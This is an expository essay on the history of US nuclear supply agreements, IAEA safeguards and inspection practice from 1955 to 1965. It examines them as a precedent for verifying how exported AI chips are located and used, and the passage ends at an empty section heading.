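# Supplier-imposed nuclear safeguards as a precedent for chip-based AI verification

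## What nuclear safeguards do, and what is asked of AI chips

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and related measures by which an outside body checks whether a country is using nuclear material and equipment as it promised. They began in 1955, when the United States started selling reactors and fuel to other countries on condition that it could inspect what the buyers did with them. Other exporting states soon did much the same, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later took over most of this work. The IAEA (1983) considered these supply deals the first international agreements to include a way of checking compliance. Earlier agreements had relied mainly on the parties' good faith.

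A reactor that makes electricity or medical isotopes also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Once the reactor is in the buyer's country, the seller no longer controls it, and the buyer's government may change. So before shipping anything, the seller requires the buyer to accept a condition of supply, which is a promise or a form of inspection. The seller fears diversion, in which the buyer moves the supplied item, or material made with it, to a use or place that the terms of supply forbid.

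The US government now has a similar worry about AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. The same rack of chips can serve a bank's customers or a hostile state's cyber unit, and a buyer can resell it to someone US export rules bar from buying it. One answer is a chip mandate, a legal or contractual requirement that exported chips include or work with a way to check where they are or how their owners use them. Members of Congress proposed one in 2025 in the Chip Security Act.

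### From reactor fuel to a bomb

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that more readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The IAEA (2022) classes uranium as low enriched below 20 per cent uranium-235 and as high enriched at 20 per cent or above. The threshold matters because a state can use high enriched uranium in an explosive device without enriching it further.

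The plutonium route to explosive material starts in the reactor. When a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. This happens in any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, whatever the reactor's purpose. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant extracts it. Reprocessing also has a civilian use, because the plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. Governments looked for a way around this problem in an international study that ended in March 1980. According to the IAEA, they found no easy technical means of keeping states from obtaining explosive material, and no way to rank the fuel cycles by risk.

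Getting the uranium or plutonium is the hard part of making a nuclear bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes design and assembly as relatively simple by comparison, and gives this as a major reason why inspectors track these materials. Both give off radiation that instruments can detect and measure. Tracking was also easier in the early years because the materials were scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries.

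The IAEA plans inspections using a "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material would matter. This is the approximate amount at which nobody can rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive, set at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in high enriched uranium. These amounts exceed the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction because they allow for processing losses. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts, assuming it had already built and tested every necessary plant.

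| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to finished metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| High enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium as an oxide or other pure compound | As for the metals | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
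| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The thresholds are conventions, and not everyone uses the same ones. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that Moore considers chronically too small, so any change becomes a political fight among its member states. Moore writes that there is arguably a gap in the system if a state could build a weapon with less than 8 kg. The gap is probably smaller at reactors than the 8 kg figure suggests, because inspectors at a common type of power reactor count individual fuel assemblies, and a single assembly normally holds at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. Plants that handle uranium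 or plutonium as powder, gas or solution are harder to safeguard because inspectors have to measure the material instead of counting items.

### Auditors without police powers

The IAEA has described its role as that of an "objective international auditor", and the comparison is fair. A plant's operator records every movement of nuclear material and takes inventory at intervals. The government sends the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, count and measure the material, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. A state that wanted to cheat might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant during the inspection. It might also leave the declared fuel alone and secretly put undeclared uranium in the reactor to make unrecorded plutonium.

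Inspectors aim to notice such things early enough for other governments to respond. They do not offer certainty or physically stop diversions. Stieff Research and Development Co. wrote in *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, a paper for a 1977 study for the US Congress, that the agency has no police powers and "cannot prevent a diversion". If the IAEA's board finds a breach, it can demand a remedy, report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off the agency's assistance, and ask the state to return what it received.

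Any harsher response is up to other governments. The IAEA conceded in 1983 that detection might not deter a state that expected no effective penalty. Deterrence therefore depends on a would-be violator believing both that inspectors would probably catch it and that somebody would then penalize it, and inspectors can influence only the first belief.

### One plant or the whole country

A country might have two reactors, one bought abroad and the other built by its own engineers and run on uranium from its own mine.

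Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors monitor the imported reactor, its fuel and the plutonium that forms in it. That plutonium stays under safeguards when it leaves the reactor, for instance to go to a reprocessing plant. The inspectors have no right to inspect the home-built reactor. The country can extract plutonium from that reactor's fuel and stockpile it without breaking any safeguards agreement, and the inspectors will still truthfully report that everything they are responsible for monitoring remains in peaceful use.

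Under full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA calls comprehensive, the country accepts inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, wherever it came from. The safeguards cover both reactors and any plant the country builds later, so hiding any of these facilities would itself be a breach.

Some countries have had all their existing plants inspected without having to accept inspection of new ones. If the imaginary country signed a separate item-specific agreement for its home-built reactor, inspectors would be visiting everything it had, but it could build a third reactor the next year and keep them out of it. At the end of 1982, by the IAEA's count, Argentina, Brazil and five other states were in roughly this position, while India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa ran both inspected and uninspected plants.

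Item-specific safeguards are in one respect stricter than full-scope safeguards, because a country that accepts them may not put the supplied item to any military use. Full-scope safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are meant only to keep material out of nuclear explosives, so a country may, under certain conditions, withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine.

### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

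The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its statute requires it to promote civilian nuclear energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives or supervises serves no military purpose. It may also apply safeguards to a deal between states if they ask it to, and most of its early inspection work came from such requests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a separate agreement that opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its parties rely on the IAEA for inspection.

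The NPT divides states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All others are non-nuclear-weapon states, including India, which exploded its first device in 1974. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty must renounce nuclear explosives and accept full-scope safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states undertake not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty does not require them to accept inspections of their own plants. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the treaty. In 2024 the IAEA was still applying item-specific safeguards in all three, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

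### Why chips are a point of control

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Training a model means repeatedly feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers, which may number in the many billions, until its output improves. A single chip would take far too long, so developers link chips in data centres. In 2023 Baker wrote of "thousands of highly specialized chips", and the scale has grown since. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Those twenty doublings amount to about a millionfold increase. Part of it came from better chips and the rest from using more of them.

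The board's case for monitoring chips resembles the case for monitoring uranium. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power. The hardware fills large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and inspectors can count chips and measure what they can do. A supplier can also refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone who has software can copy it. Chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining ever was, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A condition imposed on TSMC, or on the few firms that design such chips, would cover most of the world's supply. The board adds that the power to refuse a sale makes the subject contentious, since some states already use it through export controls.

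The analogy between nuclear material and AI chips is weaker when it comes to how chips are used. Eight kilograms of missing plutonium are alarming whatever the explanation, but a chip can be exactly where its buyer said it would be and still be training a model that the seller or a treaty forbids.

That gap widens when the aim is an agreement between states rather than a condition on a sale. In Baker's examples, such an agreement might require developers to stop training a model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level, or to get an independent auditor's approval before any high-risk training run. To verify such rules, a government has to confirm that developers in another country are following them, without learning their trade secrets or obtaining the model.

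No one can yet do this by examining a model's inner workings, which even its developers understand poorly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks more modest checks are feasible now or soon: establishing how much computing power a developer has, where it is, whether it is used to train models or to run them, and whether the developer carried out the safety tests it promised. The experts the board cites disagree widely about how far the chips themselves could supply such evidence between rival states. Optimists think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars before production at scale could begin, while pessimists think it cannot work at all.

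### Two questions for the nuclear record

People who cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent for chips may be making either of two claims. The first is that supplier safeguards stopped buyers from misusing what they had bought. This matters to an official who wants to keep American chips out of the wrong hands, and testing it requires looking at particular cases to see which reactor was involved, whose material was used, and who noticed any misuse. The second is that an inspection scheme that began as one exporter's sales condition grew into a system that most states accepted. This matters to anyone who hopes chip conditions could one day be used to verify a treaty, and the relevant evidence is who signed, who refused, and what they got in return.

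Safeguards can work as written without preventing a bomb, since a buyer could keep every promise about an imported reactor and make a bomb with a home-built one. Weak inspections may also accustom governments to inspectors, making stronger inspections easier to agree on. Baker relies on this effect, noting that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones and urging that AI verification start with an incomplete system too. That order of events does not prove that the weak systems made the strong ones possible. By Baker's own account, governments greatly tightened inspections because Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite the existing ones.

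## Safeguards in the United States' own supply agreements, 1955–1965

For nearly a decade after the Second World War, the United States kept its nuclear technology largely to itself. In November 1945 it declared with Britain and Canada that they would not share information on the industrial uses of atomic energy until there were "effective enforceable safeguards". *Safeguarding Atoms for Peace* (Willrich 1966) traces the later inspection system back to this declaration, which Congress wrote into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. American officials at first wanted much stronger controls than inspection. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would have owned and run every critical nuclear plant. According to *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001), analysts of the period also considered leaving the plants in national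 hands and sending inspectors, but emphatically rejected the idea as too weak.

After the Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union and Britain built their own bombs. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. Governments with nuclear material would give some of it to a new international agency, which would put it to peaceful use around the world.

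Setting up that agency, the IAEA, took nearly four years. The United States did not want to delay its exports that long, so it wrote inspection rights into its own agreements with individual buyers. This was close to the method that the analysts of the 1940s had rejected. Ozga argues that decision makers knew what they were giving up but thought an imperfect system was better than none.

The best record of how these agreements worked is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a volume of congressional hearings. It includes the texts of several agreements and describes inspections by the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then in charge of both weapons production and civilian nuclear work. Much of the testimony comes from officials defending their own programme, though members of Congress sometimes questioned them sharply.

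### Section 123

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed significant nuclear exports only to countries that had an agreement for cooperation with the United States. The buyer had to guarantee that it would not use what it received for nuclear weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose, and would not pass anything on without permission. The Commission and the State Department negotiated each agreement. The President then had to determine that the agreement would promote, and not pose an unreasonable risk to, "the common defense and security". It could take effect only after the text had been before the Joint Committee for 30 days.

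Turkey negotiated the first agreement under the act, and Israel and Brazil signed theirs in the summer of 1955. By the end of September 1958 the United States had 42 agreements in force with 40 countries, 30 for research and 12 for power. The number then levelled off, and Willrich gives 39 for the end of 1964, including those with the IAEA and with Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six western European states. By then the Commission had sent about $117.5 million worth of nuclear material abroad.

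The research agreements, which came first, covered small reactors and small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. They allowed the United States to do little more than observe the reactor and its fuel from time to time. The Commission's staff thought this adequate because exports of this kind had little or no military value.

Power reactors would make plutonium in quantity, so from 1956 the United States wrote much fuller inspection rights into agreements that went beyond small research reactors. The staff reasoned that reactors making a lot of plutonium were still years away, so the United States could secure very broad rights at once and work out later how to use them. Those rights were easier to obtain while buyers still had no large plants to inspect.

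Buyers accepted these terms because they wanted the goods and the United States offered them cheaply. It gave Turkey a grant towards a research reactor, then paired the Turkish institute with Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose scientists suggested useful problems to work on. It leased uranium to Brazil for 4.75 per cent of its value, plus payment for whatever the reactor consumed. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American technology and materials were an extremely favourable way of generating nuclear power. He argued that every sale of an American reactor or fuel put another plant under safeguards that might otherwise have had none, an argument that depended on the United States remaining an attractive supplier.

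### What a buyer signed

Brazil's 1965 agreement is a good example of the fuller kind of agreement. It was to replace the 1955 research agreement and run for ten years. Brazil wanted uranium enriched to 93 per cent for its 5-megawatt research reactor at São Paulo, and the Commission insisted on stronger safeguards in return. The danger was the fuel itself, since the reactor would produce no recoverable plutonium from it.

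The agreement's safeguards article begins with a peaceful-use guarantee that Brazil will use whatever it receives "solely for civil purposes". It then gives the United States the right to review the design of any reactor that the United States supplies or that will use American material, to check that the reactor has a civilian purpose and that inspectors will be able to do their work there.

The operator had to keep records of its nuclear material and report on it. Inspectors had access at all times to the places and data they needed to account for the material and confirm that its use was peaceful. The Commission's staff regarded this right of access as the centre of the system, and thought it broad enough to allow any inspection method that might later prove necessary in practice.

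These rights extend to material that the United States never shipped. If Brazil burns American fuel in a reactor of its own design, the plutonium that forms there comes under safeguards. If Brazil then uses that plutonium as fuel, whatever the fuel produces also comes under safeguards. The staff called this principle "pursuit". Without it, a buyer could return all the original uranium and keep the plutonium without conditions.

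The reprocessing clause covered the stage at which a buyer might extract that plutonium. Brazil could not alter the form or content of used fuel after removing it from the reactor, and had to send it to a Commission plant or another plant the Commission accepted. Any plutonium recovered belonged to Brazil, but the United States could keep or buy whatever exceeded the needs of Brazil's civilian programme, and could veto transfer of this surplus to a third country.

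Retransfer clauses worked similarly elsewhere. A 1965 amendment let Austria make American uranium into fuel for foreign customers, but only if those customers had their own suitable agreements with the United States.

If a buyer broke the terms and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could suspend or end the agreement and demand its materials and equipment back. It also limited the harm a breach could do. Brazil could hold no more than 15 kg of uranium-235 at a time, apart from an allowance for fuel that was cooling or in transit. Highly enriched uranium could go only to reactors able to run on 8 kg of uranium-235 or less, about a third of the IAEA's present "significant quantity" of 25 kg. Because these limits and control over reprocessing left the buyer with little worth diverting, they probably did as much as inspection to keep American research fuel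 out of weapons.

### How the Commission inspected

In July 1965 the Commission's Division of International Affairs described a typical inspection, cautioning that actual visits varied. The Commission drew up its inspection schedule every six months. How often inspectors visited a plant depended on the type of reactor, the kind and amount of nuclear material it used or produced, and whether the country had a reprocessing plant, which would let the country act on a diversion much faster.

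The Commission took these criteria from the IAEA. For reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, the number of visits rose with the reactor's productive capacity, to a maximum of six a year. The formula was based on the assumption that inspectors should be able to detect the loss of 200 grams of fissionable material between visits. Today's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, forty times as much, so the early standard was demanding, at least on paper.

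Before visiting a buyer country, inspectors in Washington compared its periodic reports with the Commission's own record of every American shipment there and listed any differences to resolve during the visit. They looked especially hard at claimed losses, comparing each figure with past losses from similar processes. Plants that make or reprocess fuel always lose some material in pipes, scrap and waste, so reporting a false loss is an obvious way to hide a theft. About three weeks before the visit, the American embassy told the host government that the inspectors were coming and where they hoped to go.

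On arrival, the inspectors checked the country's central records, if it kept any, and then the records at each plant. These checks alone could not expose serious cheating. The staff pointed out that safeguards abroad had to allow for diversion by the government itself, with the help of the plant's managers and workers. Such a government would surely keep orderly false records. Records became much more useful when material moved between countries, because a second party then had its own figures.

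The inspectors started with the unused fuel elements in storage, which were sealed rods or plate assemblies containing the uranium. They counted the elements and compared serial numbers with the shipping papers. They then scanned a selection with a gamma-ray spectrometer, a portable instrument that measures the energy and intensity of gamma radiation. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. By comparing the intensity of these rays with that from a similar sample of known content, an inspector could estimate how much uranium-235 an element contained without cutting it open.

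Used fuel is too radioactive to handle, but its radioactivity also makes it harder to fake. Inspectors counted the elements in the storage pool and looked for the blue glow, called Cerenkov radiation, that used fuel gives off under water. Where possible, they also had the operator lift an element towards the surface and watched the radiation reading rise. Both checks showed that the element had been in a working reactor, but they didn't measure how much uranium or plutonium it still contained.

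The fuel inside a running reactor was the hardest to check. In a pool-type reactor an inspector could usually look down through the water and count the elements. In other types he had to rely on indirect signs. One was the reactor's power, which he could read from the main meter and also calculate from the cooling water:

heat output = rate of water flow × heat capacity of water × rise in temperature

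In an invented example, 10 kg of water a second warming by 6 °C would carry away about 250 kilowatts, since each kilogram absorbs 4.2 kilojoules per degree. If the meter showed a very different figure, the inspector would want to know why. He could also compare the positions of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so limit the chain reaction, with those on earlier visits. If some fuel were missing, the rods would have to be further out for the core to run at the same power. Sometimes the operator swapped fuel elements while the inspector watched how the rod settings changed.

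Most of the instruments behind these checks belonged to the operator, who could tamper with them. The Commission's staff had hoped that tamper-proof instruments would reduce the need for visits, but reported in February 1965 that such instruments were "not easy to achieve". Even a power meter that nobody had tampered with could not give an exact figure for plutonium production. The staff were more hopeful about simpler devices that would only show whether someone had opened the reactor.

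At laboratories and fuel plants, inspectors weighed powders and solutions and took samples back to Commission laboratories. At research sites they also reviewed the experiments to make sure that none served a military purpose. The final check came when the used fuel reached a reprocessing plant in the United States or another plant under safeguards, where chemists could measure what it contained. In the American plants, the supplier made this measurement itself and did not need to trust the buyer's books or meters. The check would become less independent as more countries reprocessed their own fuel.

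### The material balance

All this counting and measuring feeds into one calculation, which works much like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − consumption − closing stock

If the result is zero, the inspectors found what they expected from the records. A positive result means something is missing, or somebody measured or recorded it wrongly.

Indonesia had a typical small reactor, an American TRIGA Mark II, which started up at Bandung in October 1964. It produced 250 kilowatts of heat, and the country held about 3 kg of American uranium-235. A Commission inspector visited in January 1965 and, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearings, was well received and accounted for all the material.

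The table gives an example balance for six months at a reactor of this size. All the figures except the 3 kg are invented. They assume 75 fuel elements at the start, each containing 40 grams of uranium-235 when new, and 40 days at full power. At 250 kilowatts, that comes to 10 megawatt-days and uses up roughly 12 grams of uranium-235.

| Entry | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Opening stock (75 elements) | 3,000 g |
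| Receipts (4 new elements) | + 160 g |
| Shipments (2 used elements returned to the United States) | − 75 g |
| Consumption in the reactor | − 12 g |
| Stock that should be there (77 elements) | 3,073 g |
| Closing stock the inspector finds (76 elements) | − 3,033 g |
| Material unaccounted for | 40 g |

The inspector knows that one new element is missing because he counted 76 and expected 77. Measurement alone might not have revealed the loss. Commission staff put the accuracy of even very elaborate control systems at around 2 or 3 per cent, and 2 per cent of this stock is about 61 grams, more than the missing element contained.

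At plants where inspectors have to measure material instead of counting items, the same percentage error can hide much more material. The Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts could make over 100 kg of plutonium a year. If a reprocessing plant measured 100 kg a year with an error of 2 per cent, the uncertainty would be 2 kg a year. Four years of undetected losses at that rate would total 8 kg, the IAEA's current significant quantity for plutonium.

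### Weaknesses of the system

The clean result in Indonesia was an easy one because the country's whole stock of uranium-235 was about an eighth of a significant quantity of high enriched uranium, and a small research reactor often stops working if somebody removes much of its fuel. Most American inspections up to 1965 were of this kind. They showed that foreign governments would let inspectors in and that the procedures were workable, but not whether inspectors would catch a government diverting plutonium from a large power plant, because inspectors had hardly begun to visit such plants. The Commission's staff thought the number of inspectors would have to grow "many fold" as nuclear power spread.

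The staff acknowledged that they could not quantify how well safeguards prevented diversion. They called this a political question because the answer depended on how a government weighed the risk of being caught. They still thought a high probability of detection would make prevention "nearly total". They may have been right, but they had no case of attempted diversion to test this on.

Because these safeguards were item-specific, they also missed some plants altogether. In 1965, American safeguards covered the smaller of Israel's two reactors, at Nahal Soreq, which ran on American fuel, but not the larger one in the Negev desert. Commission officials mentioned the larger reactor to the committee only when a congressman asked how many reactors Israel had.

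Another difficulty was that the United States was judging its own customers, many of whom were allies it did not want to embarrass. Strict inspections might also send buyers to a less demanding seller, and the Commission's staff warned that such competition would be a major threat to the system. Seaborg accepted that inspection by an international body would be more objective. As early as 1956, the United States had added a clause to its agreements providing for a possible transfer of inspections to such a body, and it later made the transfer through trilateral agreements with the buyer and the IAEA.

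Inspection by the supplier also depended on diplomatic relations between the two governments. By April 1965 the United States and Indonesia were on such bad terms that Senator Albert Gore, who chaired the hearing, asked what would happen to the nuclear agreement if relations broke down altogether. Seaborg replied only that the matter was under study at the highest levels. Indonesia was meeting all its obligations at the time, but inspectors arranged their visits through the American embassy, which a diplomatic break might have closed.

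Expiry dates also caused trouble. Less than a week before Brazil's agreement was due to end on 2 August 1965, officials learned that its replacement would have to go through the Brazilian congress, leaving a gap between agreements while American uranium was still in the country. The committee's executive director, John Conway, asked what would happen if Brazil never ratified the new agreement. The Commission's general counsel replied that safeguards continued after an agreement expired, and that other governments had always accepted this. Brazil would have to return the fuel within a reasonable time, which the two governments would have to agree on. Another official thought the United States could recover it through "normal diplomatic action". The two governments covered the gap with an exchange of notes.

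A similar gap had arisen with Israel's agreement that April, and the Commission had covered it with an assurance from the Israeli government. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, complained about relying on "emergency, patchwork notes and letters". His complaint was fair, because the arrangement worked only as long as Brazil and Israel wanted more American fuel. A government that no longer needed any would have had less reason to cooperate.

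Finally, the agreements placed most of the duties on the recipient. Brazil gave American inspectors access to its reactors but received no right to inspect American ones. The imbalance was greatest with Canada, itself a major supplier of uranium. In its 1955 agreement Canada promised not to use what it received from the United States for weapons, while the United States remained free to use Canadian supplies for that purpose and did use Canadian uranium in its weapons programme.

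## How American safeguards were handed to the IAEA

From 1956, the United States included a clause in its nuclear agreements about transferring safeguards to the IAEA. The clause required the United States and the buyer only to consult about a transfer, because the IAEA did not open until 1957. Even then, the agency had no inspectors or inspection rules, and its members disagreed about whether it should have either. In September 1958, Japan proposed that the IAEA take over safeguards on the nuclear supplies Japan received from the United States. The United States agreed to a transfer once the agency was ready, which took another five years.

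In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), Fischer explains what delayed the handover. He was an insider who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until the early 1980s, but he is often blunt.

### Euratom inspects itself

In the late 1950s, western Europe was the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union that planned to use nuclear power on a large scale, so the IAEA needed to work there if it was going to matter as an inspector. But in 1958 the United States negotiated a joint power programme with Euratom that aimed for 1,000 megawatts of electrical capacity by the end of 1963, and the United States let Euratom run the safeguards. Euratom promised only to consult the IAEA to make the two systems "reasonably compatible".

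Sterling Cole, the American who headed the IAEA, sent angry telegrams to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and to President Eisenhower. The American member of the IAEA's board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Strauss sided with Cole at a meeting in Washington that June, where they argued that other regions might set up their own atomic organisations to escape international inspection.

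They lost because Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about strengthening western European institutions and binding West Germany to its neighbours. Eisenhower and the department also had a good practical argument, that Euratom was already applying safeguards and the IAEA was not.

The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of western Europe until the late 1970s. It also lost the agency Soviet support. The Soviet Union distrusted West Germany's nuclear industry more than any other country's, and now it could not monitor that industry through the IAEA. Euratom's inspectors were independent of the German government, but this did little to reassure the Soviet Union, which was outside Euratom. According to Fischer, the Soviet Union therefore had no reason to help build up the IAEA's safeguards, and it sided with India and other critics of the safeguards.

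### Rules for small reactors, then for large ones

In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet backing, that the IAEA hold off on setting up a safeguards division. The agency's board rejected this 17 to 6. Canada and Japan then tried to get safeguards started with a real case. Canada in effect donated natural uranium for JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the IAEA to safeguard it. In January 1959, after several days of discussion, the board approved rules for this one reactor 16 to 2, with 4 abstentions.

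The board asked for general rules so that it would not have to repeat that process for every shipment. The agency's staff drafted them, and a committee of experts under Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, rewrote them. When the draft went to a conference of all the member states, 19 of them voted against even taking note of it. The board approved the rules on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition.

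These rules, known by their document number, INFCIRC/26, applied to reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which included research reactors but not large power stations. The rules applied safeguards permanently to some items, such as a reactor a government had placed under inspection, and temporarily to others, such as a plant while it held inspected fuel. Fischer quotes a description of the document as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". But it was the first common standard for safeguards, and the United States could not have transferred its inspections without one.

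The size limit soon became a problem because Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India (the American ones were for Tarapur), and Britain was selling one to Japan. In February 1963 the board agreed, with no votes against, to extend the rules to reactors of any size, and gave final approval a year later. India had sharply criticised the 1961 rules but did not object to the extension. Fischer suggests the pending sales may explain this.

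Randers then led a second working group, which rewrote the whole system as INFCIRC/66. The board approved it provisionally in February 1965 by 22 votes to none, with two abstentions, and unanimously that September. Charles Thomas, the State Department's officer for atomic energy affairs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that it was fundamentally the same system with the ambiguities removed. For example, the old text had not properly defined what it meant for inspectors to have "access at all times". In 1966 the board added procedures for reprocessing plants, where a country would separate its plutonium. The IAEA had no agreed procedures for these plants before then. The board added fuel fabrication plants in 1968.

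### Why the Soviet Union changed sides

The votes became so one-sided because the Soviet Union had changed its policy. In June 1963 its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to large reactors and told a startled board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

Fischer considers three explanations for the change. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, credited mainly the improvement in relations between Moscow and Washington after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A second possibility is that the Soviet Union had learned from its experience with China. Khrushchev later wrote that Soviet experts had shared almost everything with the Chinese bomb programme, and that a prototype bomb was packed for shipment when Moscow cancelled the delivery. Fischer warns that Khrushchev was not always a reliable witness. Fischer himself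 has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was West Germany's growing nuclear programme.

Later events fit that explanation. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same. But fear of West Germany can't fully explain the change in the Soviet position, because Fischer himself says the same fear had helped turn the Soviet Union against IAEA safeguards after the Euratom agreement. Something must have persuaded the Soviet Union by 1963 to back stronger international inspection, even though nobody knew whether it would ever reach West Germany. The thaw with the United States and the break with China are both plausible reasons.

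### Persuasion or coercion

Once the IAEA had rules, the Kennedy administration had to decide how hard to push its customers to accept them. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission debated this from 1961 to 1963. For years American officials had tried to form a common front with the other Western suppliers, who disagreed about how intrusive inspection should be. Many buyers also had misgivings about the IAEA. The administration concluded that it should generally rely on persuasion and avoid more coercive methods where it could.

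The buyers needed a lot of persuading to accept IAEA inspectors. According to Fischer, every American partner except Japan objected strenuously at first. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, but an IAEA inspector might come from a country they were quarrelling with.

In practice the policy was firmer than "persuasion" suggests. The United States decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in every new or amended agreement, except those with Euratom. It did not cancel existing agreements, and did not need to, because most of the research agreements had initial terms of only five years and a reluctant buyer would soon have to ask for an extension. A buyer that still refused IAEA safeguards would have to do without American fuel.

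In 1965, Representative William Bates asked why the United States did not make every country buy through the IAEA, which would have made the agency's safeguards automatic. Henry Smyth, the American representative to the agency, answered that this would involve more red tape, and that the United States could make the same inspections compulsory by writing them into its own agreements. The United States therefore kept selling directly to other countries and transferred only the inspections to the IAEA.

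### The agreement with Japan

Japan, the one willing partner, went first, signing a trilateral agreement with the United States and the IAEA on 23 September 1963. The agreement came into force on 1 November and covered two large reactors and eleven smaller reactors and experimental assemblies. The text, *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), is in "The World and Japan" Database.

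The agreement depends on an inventory, kept by the IAEA, of the American equipment and material in Japan. Japan promised not to use anything on the list for any military purpose (section 1). The United States made the same promise about plutonium that formed in the listed reactors and that Japan later sent to America (section 2). This was more than Canada had obtained in 1955, but the United States could still send the plutonium to an uninspected plant if it put an equal amount of other material under IAEA safeguards for inspectors to check instead (sections 11 and 15).

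The IAEA agreed to check that both governments kept their promises (section 3). It could review reactor designs, examine records and reports, and carry out routine and special inspections. It did not have to inspect mines, or nuclear material that Japan held only in small amounts (up to 200 grams for plutonium). Japan could also ask it to exempt reactors of under 3 megawatts, up to a combined total of 6 megawatts. A quarter-megawatt reactor like Indonesia's would have qualified.

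The two governments added new shipments to the list by joint notice, normally within two weeks of arrival. The IAEA then had 30 days to object that it could not apply safeguards to them (section 6). Plutonium made in a listed reactor came under safeguards as soon as it formed (section 8), so the American principle of "pursuit" continued under the IAEA.

Section 5 suspended the United States' rights under its own agreement with Japan for each item only while that item was on the inventory. Anything the IAEA had no procedures for stayed under American safeguards. In 1963 that would have included a reprocessing plant.

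The United States also kept a veto over re-exports, since goods could go from Japan to a third country only if both governments authorised the transfer. A transferred item came off the list only if IAEA safeguards continued to apply or other safeguards "generally consistent" with them replaced them (section 10).

If Japan broke the agreement, the IAEA's board would first call on it to correct the breach. If Japan had used the goods for a military purpose and did not correct this in a reasonable time, the board would report the breach and could cut off the agency's assistance. The board could also call on the United States to ask for its goods back (section 14). The IAEA could not recover them itself, since it had not supplied them. Japan could take a dispute to arbitration, but the board's decision could take effect in the meantime (section 21).

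The agreement was to last four years, and any party could end it sooner on six months' notice (section 26). If it ended, there would be no inventory, so the suspended American rights would revive. It was less clear what would happen if the agreement stayed in force but the IAEA could not do its job, for instance because Japan was keeping inspectors out of a plant. Section 14 provided for the agency to suspend its safeguards on that plant, but not for the plant to come off the inventory, and American rights would return only once the plant was off it. The United States could have given notice to end the agreement, but six months is a long time to wait when a government may be diverting plutonium. There is no sign that Japan ever took advantage of this gap.

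A February 1968 addendum to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963) contains a protocol extending the arrangement. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* is the text of a successor agreement, which accompanies the new cooperation agreement that Japan and the United States signed that same month.

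### Short renewals until the buyer agreed

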